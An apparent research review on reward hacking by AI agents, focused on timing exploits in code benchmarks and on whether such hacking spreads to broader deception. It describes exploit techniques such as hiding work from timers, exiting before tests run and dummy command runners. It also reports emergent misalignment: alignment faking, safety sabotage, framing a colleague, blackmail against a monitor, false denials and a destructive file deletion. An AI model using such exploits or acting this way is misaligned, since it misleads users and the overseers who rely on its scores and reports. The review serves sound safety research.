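Patches can also undo each other. On KernelBench, after the overly strict checks had been relaxed, Gemini's own attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time against the second version of the verifier, 61 percent against the fifth, and 0 percent against the eighth. A designer should keep every known exploit and rerun them all after each change. Old repairs have to stay in place too, because agents used the openings when *HPCAgent-Bench* relaxed its protections.

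### Repair, instruction and punishment

Telling the agent not to cheat is easy, but the results are inconsistent. METR tested four added instructions, with 20 runs each, on a task where o3 had to speed up a training script. Asking o3 to solve the task as intended, not to cheat, or not to reward hack made almost no difference, and it still planned to hack in most runs. When the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with real-world consequences, o3 planned to hack in 14 of 20 runs.

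A one-week replication published by BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, got a different result with a threat. o3 hacked in all 10 runs with the original prompt, and explaining the rules more clearly didn't help. A warning that any attempt at cheating would "result in disqualification" reduced this to 3 in 10. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but a language model judged the submitted answers, so a better-hidden hack could have counted as honest. Roth and colleagues also got rates close to zero by naming the forbidden files, but a designer can do that only for a known weakness.

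Punishing exploits during training does more than threatening to punish them, because it changes what the agent learns. Suppose an honest kernel earns 2 points and an exploit earns 20. If the program gives zero to every exploit it catches, cheating still earns more on average unless the program catches more than 90 percent of exploits. If it gives each caught exploit −20 points instead, it only needs to catch more than 45 percent.

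With a penalty that large, the 4.6 percent false-alarm rate in the previous section would cut the average reward for honest work from 2 points to about 1. METR raises a more serious objection, citing evidence that training against a monitor can teach a model to hide its cheating instead of stopping. METR suggests using the monitor to find exploits and then patching the scoring program.

Once a timing gap is repaired, nobody needs to recognise the exploit each time an agent tries it. An accurate clock measures the full run time of a kernel with hidden work, whatever the agent intended and however well it disguised the code. But patching doesn't remove exploits the designer hasn't found, so a fall in detected hacking doesn't prove that hacking has stopped.

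Penalties can still be useful. Some tasks, such as the one with the overwritten file, can't be repaired, and an agent that later works on other people's computers will meet weaknesses that its designer can't patch. Training in an environment without weaknesses gives it no practice in leaving them alone. A penalty is safest when it depends on something the agent can't influence by changing its explanation, such as a protected log of file access or a second clock it can't alter.

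## Whether timing exploits lead to broader deception

Closing a timing gap corrects the score, but by then a model may already have learned from the exploit. Three different claims about what happens next are easy to confuse:

- The exploit recurs on similar tasks, so a model that hid work from one benchmark's clock also hides it from another's.
- The model cheats by other means elsewhere, for example by editing test files.
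- The model deceives people or resists their oversight.

A small game-playing agent can only repeat the same timing exploit. The hopping robot that dived at its time limit might dive again in a similar simulator. But it outputs only motor torques, so it can't make a false statement, and nothing in its training connects diving with other kinds of cheating.

A language model learns about cheating from ordinary training text before it is trained to write fast code. If the later training rewards an exploit, it may strengthen only that trick, or also what the model has learned about cheats in general. Jose and Stastny (2026) suggest in *Shallow Beliefs* that ordinary training text already links reward hacking with other kinds of bad behaviour.

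Researchers use the term emergent misalignment when training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces many others. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which models trained to write insecure code went on to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice.

It's unclear whether a model would treat a timing exploit as cheating. Disabling a timer looks like cheating, but running work on a second stream may not.

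### From one exploit to others

There is fairly good evidence that learning some reward hacks makes models more likely to use others. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. After training on some of the exploits, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models used the held-out ones more often, whether or not they were prompted to hack. Qwen models did so only when prompted, so they had gained the skill without much inclination to use it.

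For *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor, Chua and colleagues trained models to imitate conversations in which an assistant exploits the way someone scores its work. Many of the tasks had nothing to do with computers. According to Yudelson and Ivanov's summary in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* (2026), the behavior carried over to unseen tasks, including more realistic ones, and to more serious hacks. Some of the models, but not all, also became misaligned in other ways. These models learned from written demonstrations, whereas a reinforcement learning agent finds exploits by trial and error.

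Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, looked for the effects of ordinary training. They built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its users don't want. For example, a sales assistant can log an invalid sale to reach its quota, and a customer-service agent can withhold the rating link from angry customers. In the coding settings, one test has an incorrect expected answer.

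The exploit rate rose in all four pairs of open models compared before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The increase was 32 to 170 percent of the starting rate, so a model that began at 20 percent would end between 26 and 54 percent. The average rise was 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent in the others. This is consistent with exploitation spreading mostly to tasks like those used in training, many of which were coding problems.

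The comparison can't show that rewarded exploits caused the rise, because Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had no access to the original training runs, and reasoning training may encourage exploits in other ways. Some of the earlier models also lacked the skill to hack the harder settings. None of the eight settings contains a timing gap.

Cheating a scorer and deceiving a person can be the same act. In the data-entry setting, one of the files the model must summarise is empty, and the scorer checks only the format of the answers. A model that invents a summary of that file passes the check and misleads the user who reads it.

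### From cheating to deception

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration that rewarding a language model for milder exploits can lead it to more serious ones, including tampering with its reward.

The best-known evidence that reward hacking can lead to broader deception is Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (November 2025). They told a model about certain hacks, either in the prompt or by training it on artificial documents, and then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding environments that Anthropic had used for its real models. The model learned to hack, and on unrelated tests it also pretended to be aligned, cooperated with malicious people and sabotaged safety research.

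In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute, using open models and the same three hacks. A program could exit with a success code before the tests ran, return an object that counts as equal to anything, or add a configuration file that interferes with the test framework. None of these is a timing exploit. If a program exits before its tests run, for example, checking later won't find a test result.

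Three groups tried to reproduce the effect on open models in 2026, with different results.

| Study | Models | How the models learned about the hacks | Broader misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3 (7B and 32B), GPT-OSS (20b and 120b) | Prompt, documents or both | Inconsistent |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama 3.3 70B | Prompt, in some runs with documents that approved of hacking | Clear increase |
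| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5, GPT-OSS 120b | Trial and error | About zero |

Golechha and colleagues measured misalignment by averaging the results of six tests. One of their most misaligned models, an Olmo 7B trained on documents, averaged 12.8 percent, mostly because of one test. In that test, Frame Colleague, an AI trading assistant learns that its firm will expand AI trading if one more human manager is caught breaking securities rules, and the assistant can fabricate a violation. The model did so in 65 percent of attempts, which contributes 65/6 = 10.8 of the 12.8 points. A second run with a different random seed gave 39 percent.

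Framing a colleague is serious deception, so the result matters even if the other scores stayed low. But it is weak evidence that the model is generally deceptive. A version of the model trained with no hacks available also became slightly more misaligned, which makes the effect of hacking harder to isolate.

Jose and Stastny found a more consistent effect. They trained Llama on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and described the possible hacks in the prompt. Misalignment rose as the model began to hack, but not in runs that never learned to hack. Their misalignment score averages ten measures, including Frame Colleague and a scenario in which the model can use blackmail to stop the installation of a monitoring system. The five runs that learned to hack without any countermeasure scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Some measures are broad, such as whether the model did something "disappointing",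 so a score of 0.3 doesn't mean that the model deceived someone 30 percent of the time.

Yudelson and Ivanov left out the documents and the hints, but their models still found many hacks. GPT-OSS learned to replace the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reports success. Another hack was to compute answers before a timer started. But GPT-OSS and Kimi both scored about zero on Anthropic's six misalignment tests, except that Kimi sometimes failed the test about disrupting a monitor, as it had before training.

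GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning before it hacked. It evidently classed the hack as cheating, but it showed no broad misalignment. A model that classes an exploit as cheating therefore doesn't necessarily become deceptive elsewhere.

### Artificial hacks and narrow tests

One objection to the positive results is that the researchers described the hacks to the models. Documents or hints about "reward hacking" may encourage a model to treat separate tricks as one kind of bad behaviour. Yudelson and Ivanov consider this a plausible reason for their null result. They think a model that finds many hacks by itself may learn a set of tricks without becoming a different character.

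The choice of model could also explain the difference. GPT-OSS 120b showed little extra misalignment in the experiment by Golechha and colleagues, even with hints in the prompt. But both of Yudelson and Ivanov's models became broadly misaligned when trained to imitate insecure code, so neither is immune. Their reinforcement learning may also have been too weak, and nearly all their environments were software tasks.

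Failed attempts may also be under-reported. One reader commented on their post that several earlier attempts to produce the effect had failed and were never published. If so, the published record overstates how reliably reward hacking leads to misalignment.

A few invented scenarios produce much of the effect, so critics can also object that the measures are narrow. Narrow tests can exaggerate misalignment, but they can also miss it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Models trained on up to 90 percent insecure code gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4 percent of the time. With only 20 percent insecure code, the rate was 22.3 percent when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the training data.

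An auditor checking whether a timing exploit has had wider effects should include prompts that look like the training tasks. A model trained on kernels might answer ordinary questions honestly but behave differently when a question appears in a coding template.

Models may also behave better when told they are being tested. When Golechha and colleagues told one of their misaligned models that it was under evaluation, its misalignment fell more than when they told it to act aligned. They tried this on only two models and consider the effect uncertain.

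### Permitting the hack in the prompt

Inoculation prompting is a way to keep a reward hack from leading to broader misalignment, though the model still learns the hack. During training, the designer adds to the prompt a sentence that permits the exploit, so the model no longer breaks a rule by using it. In one prompt, Jose and Stastny told the model that its only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. The resulting models hacked, yet scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to hack. MacDiarmid and colleagues had reported the same benefit at Anthropic.

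This result suggests that models generalize from breaking a rule more than from the exploit itself. If so, a model that hides work on a second stream without treating it as breaking a rule should generalize little from it to other situations.

Other results fit this explanation less well. Yudelson and Ivanov tried the reverse, telling an already trained model in strong terms never to hack while continuing to reward it for hacking. The hack rate fell briefly and then recovered, and the model never mentioned the ban in its transcripts. If breaking an explicit rule were enough to cause broad misalignment, the model should have become broadly misaligned, but its misalignment scores barely changed.

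Golechha and colleagues also had no clear success with inoculation. The highest misalignment on two tests came from runs with inoculation prompts, but this may be chance, because they trained an Olmo 7B model only once with each of six prompts. Jose and Stastny's experiment had five runs per condition and is better evidence that the method can work.

Permission can also leave misalignment that only some prompts reveal. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models behaved well on ordinary questions but became misaligned when a prompt resembled the inoculation prompt, even if it meant the opposite. The effect was weaker but still present when the models trained on their own outputs or on examples with reasoning, both of which are closer to reinforcement learning.

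Jose and Stastny tested whether a designer could give the permission in advance. They trained Llama on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged. After it learned to hack, however, all four runs with the documents scored higher (0.37 to 0.55) than the five runs without them. If the documents had no effect, the four highest of the nine scores would all fall in this group about once in 126 times (p = 0.008).

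A model's statements about hacking therefore poorly predict what it will learn from hacking. The documents did work in a different experiment, where they linked reward hacking to a style of moral reasoning that the model did not already associate with it. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents on this scale can add a new association more easily than override an old one.

Inoculation doesn't correct the score, so a kernel whose work the timer misses still gets a false speedup. Permitting the exploit can also make the model learn it sooner. Inoculation is most useful as a precaution in case there are gaps the designer hasn't found, since the designer can close a known gap.

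### Spread by example

Cheating can also pass between models without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, each of which worked on a programming problem with a faulty test that an honest solution always failed. The instructions forbade writing code aimed at particular test inputs. In many of the experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' earlier programs, labelled "accepted" or "rejected".

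Vaid tested whether cheating carried over by giving agents a first problem and then a second one with an empty record. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70 percent cheated on the second, compared with 32 percent of those whose first record was empty.

The models' weights were fixed throughout, so nothing the agents saw changed the models. The earlier cheat was still in the conversation when the agent reached the second problem, and the agent could follow its example. An effect of training would have persisted in a new conversation, but when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent, a difference small enough to be chance.

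In another of Vaid's experiments, cheating did not carry over to a second problem. The experiment used networks of 256 agents, and no program was labelled "accepted". Cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second. The 70 percent figure also comes from only one model, gpt-5.6-luna. When Claude Opus 5.5 was shown an accepted cheat on a single problem, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

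Copying fell from 96 to 68 percent when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Even so, about a third of agents cheated after seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected, probably in part because the record still showed them how to do it.

Systems such as CUDA-L1 prompt the model with earlier high-scoring programs, some of which may be labeled "accepted" only because the clock was inaccurate. Removing a falsely timed program from the record should work better than marking it as rejected, though Vaid leaves that for future research. It is also unknown whether training on accepted cheats causes lasting misalignment.

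### What models admit

After o3 planned the kernel that copied the scorer's answer and disabled its timer, METR asked it whether the plan matched what the user intended. o3 answered no 10 times out of 10. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its hacks did match, so it wasn't answering no to every such question.

The ten answers show that o3 could recognise the conflict when asked about it, but the question itself may have prompted that judgement, so they don't establish that o3 was considering the user's intention while it wrote the plan. They also all concern one plan, so they provide little evidence of how often o3 recognises its hacks.

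o3 told the truth about its plan, so its answer is not evidence of deception either. METR also describes its agents as very open about their methods. METR worries about the behavior that training rewards, since a model that cares about its users' intentions would pass up the exploit and receive less reward.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models cheated when the UK AI Security Institute tested them on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. A false denial is deception if the model knows it cheated, but some of the models may have considered their methods legitimate, as o3 sometimes did. The test also doesn't show that learning to exploit scorers caused the denials.

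*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by METR, lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and tried to conceal something. Overreach and deception therefore sometimes occur together, but METR chose the cases because they were clear violations, and a catalogue can't show that one led to the other.

Some people taking METR's tests, who had a financial incentive to score well, also exploited a timing gap by failing to start their clock on time, though this happened rarely. Few would conclude from this alone that those people lie in the rest of their lives.

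### Cheating rates in December 2026

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the most recent comparison of how often models cheat. The security company tested 20 models on 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which the agent cheated. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and the company ran each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

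| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The rate for Gemini 4 Neon is from Gray Swan's own page. The other rates are from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker.

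The low rates show that current training doesn't inevitably produce frequent cheating, and the two Google models show how much rates can differ within one company. The rates don't measure how often a model would exploit a timing gap. Gray Swan counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing boundaries as cheating. In one run, an agent asked to free up space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

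Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the argument that such cheating is a warning about higher-stakes settings. The tracker's data can't be used to test this argument, because they show how often each model cheats but not what made it cheat. Testing it requires training experiments, such as one that InternetUA mentions by Anthropic from August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously.

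### Timing exploits on their own

No published study appears to have trained a model on timing exploits alone and then tested whether it deceives people. Lin and colleagues made detailed counts of hidden streams, altered timers and stored answers, but they were building a benchmark and did not test how the same agents behaved outside it.

The best evidence that a timing exploit recurs on a new task comes from Yudelson and Ivanov. Their training rewarded precomputing answers before a timer started. On the new task, they expected the model to speed up its calculations by taking more processors than it should have. Instead, it mainly precomputed long calculations and reused them during the timed run. Training had also rewarded many other hacks, so the result doesn't show what the timing exploit alone would have taught the model.

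*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) comes closest to isolating a stale read. In one task, an agent repairs software and publishes a report on it. The report has to apply to the current version, but the tools also let the agent publish an old one, and the reward depends on the published report. After reinforcement learning, a small model (Qwen3.5-4B) reported nearly perfect scores while doing less of the repair. When a gain came from an old report, reading the software's current state would remove it, so the behaviour passes the counterfactual test. A gain from a current report that left out a required check would not pass that test.

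Shen then tested a model trained only on this task on a set of games with automatic hack detection. On 25 of the games, it hacked in 68 percent of runs, compared with 32 percent before training. In Wordle and Minesweeper, it exploited faults in how the game read its input, which are unrelated to old reports. This suggests that learning a stale-read exploit can lead a model to cheat in other ways. But Shen chose the 25 games as illustrations, so the rates may not hold for the whole set.

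None of Shen's tests measures whether the model lies in conversation or resists oversight. But an old report presented as current misleads anyone who relies on it, so a model could deceive a person just by repeating this kind of exploit on another task.

Shen also found that restraint learned in training can carry over to new tasks. A model trained with a penalty for exceeding its permitted resources was then tested on 32 new tasks in which the rules for reports and approvals changed partway through. It finished 89.1 percent of attempts without a violation, compared with 53.1 percent for a model trained without the penalty. Both models completed all the real work. The penalty was based on a record of the agent's actions, not on its explanations.

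To isolate the effect of timing exploits, researchers could train copies of one model on the same kernel tasks under three evaluators. The first would have a clock that misses work on other streams, and the second an accurate clock. The third would have an accurate clock and an equally rewarding loophole unrelated to timing, such as an output check that accepts stored answers. Researchers would then test each copy on new benchmarks with faulty clocks, on tasks with other loopholes, and for honesty towards users. If the first copy became less honest than the second, the exploit would be the likely cause. Comparing the first copy with the third would show whether timing exploits affect honesty differently from the other loophole. Each version would need several runs, because results like those on Frame Colleague vary widely with the random seed.
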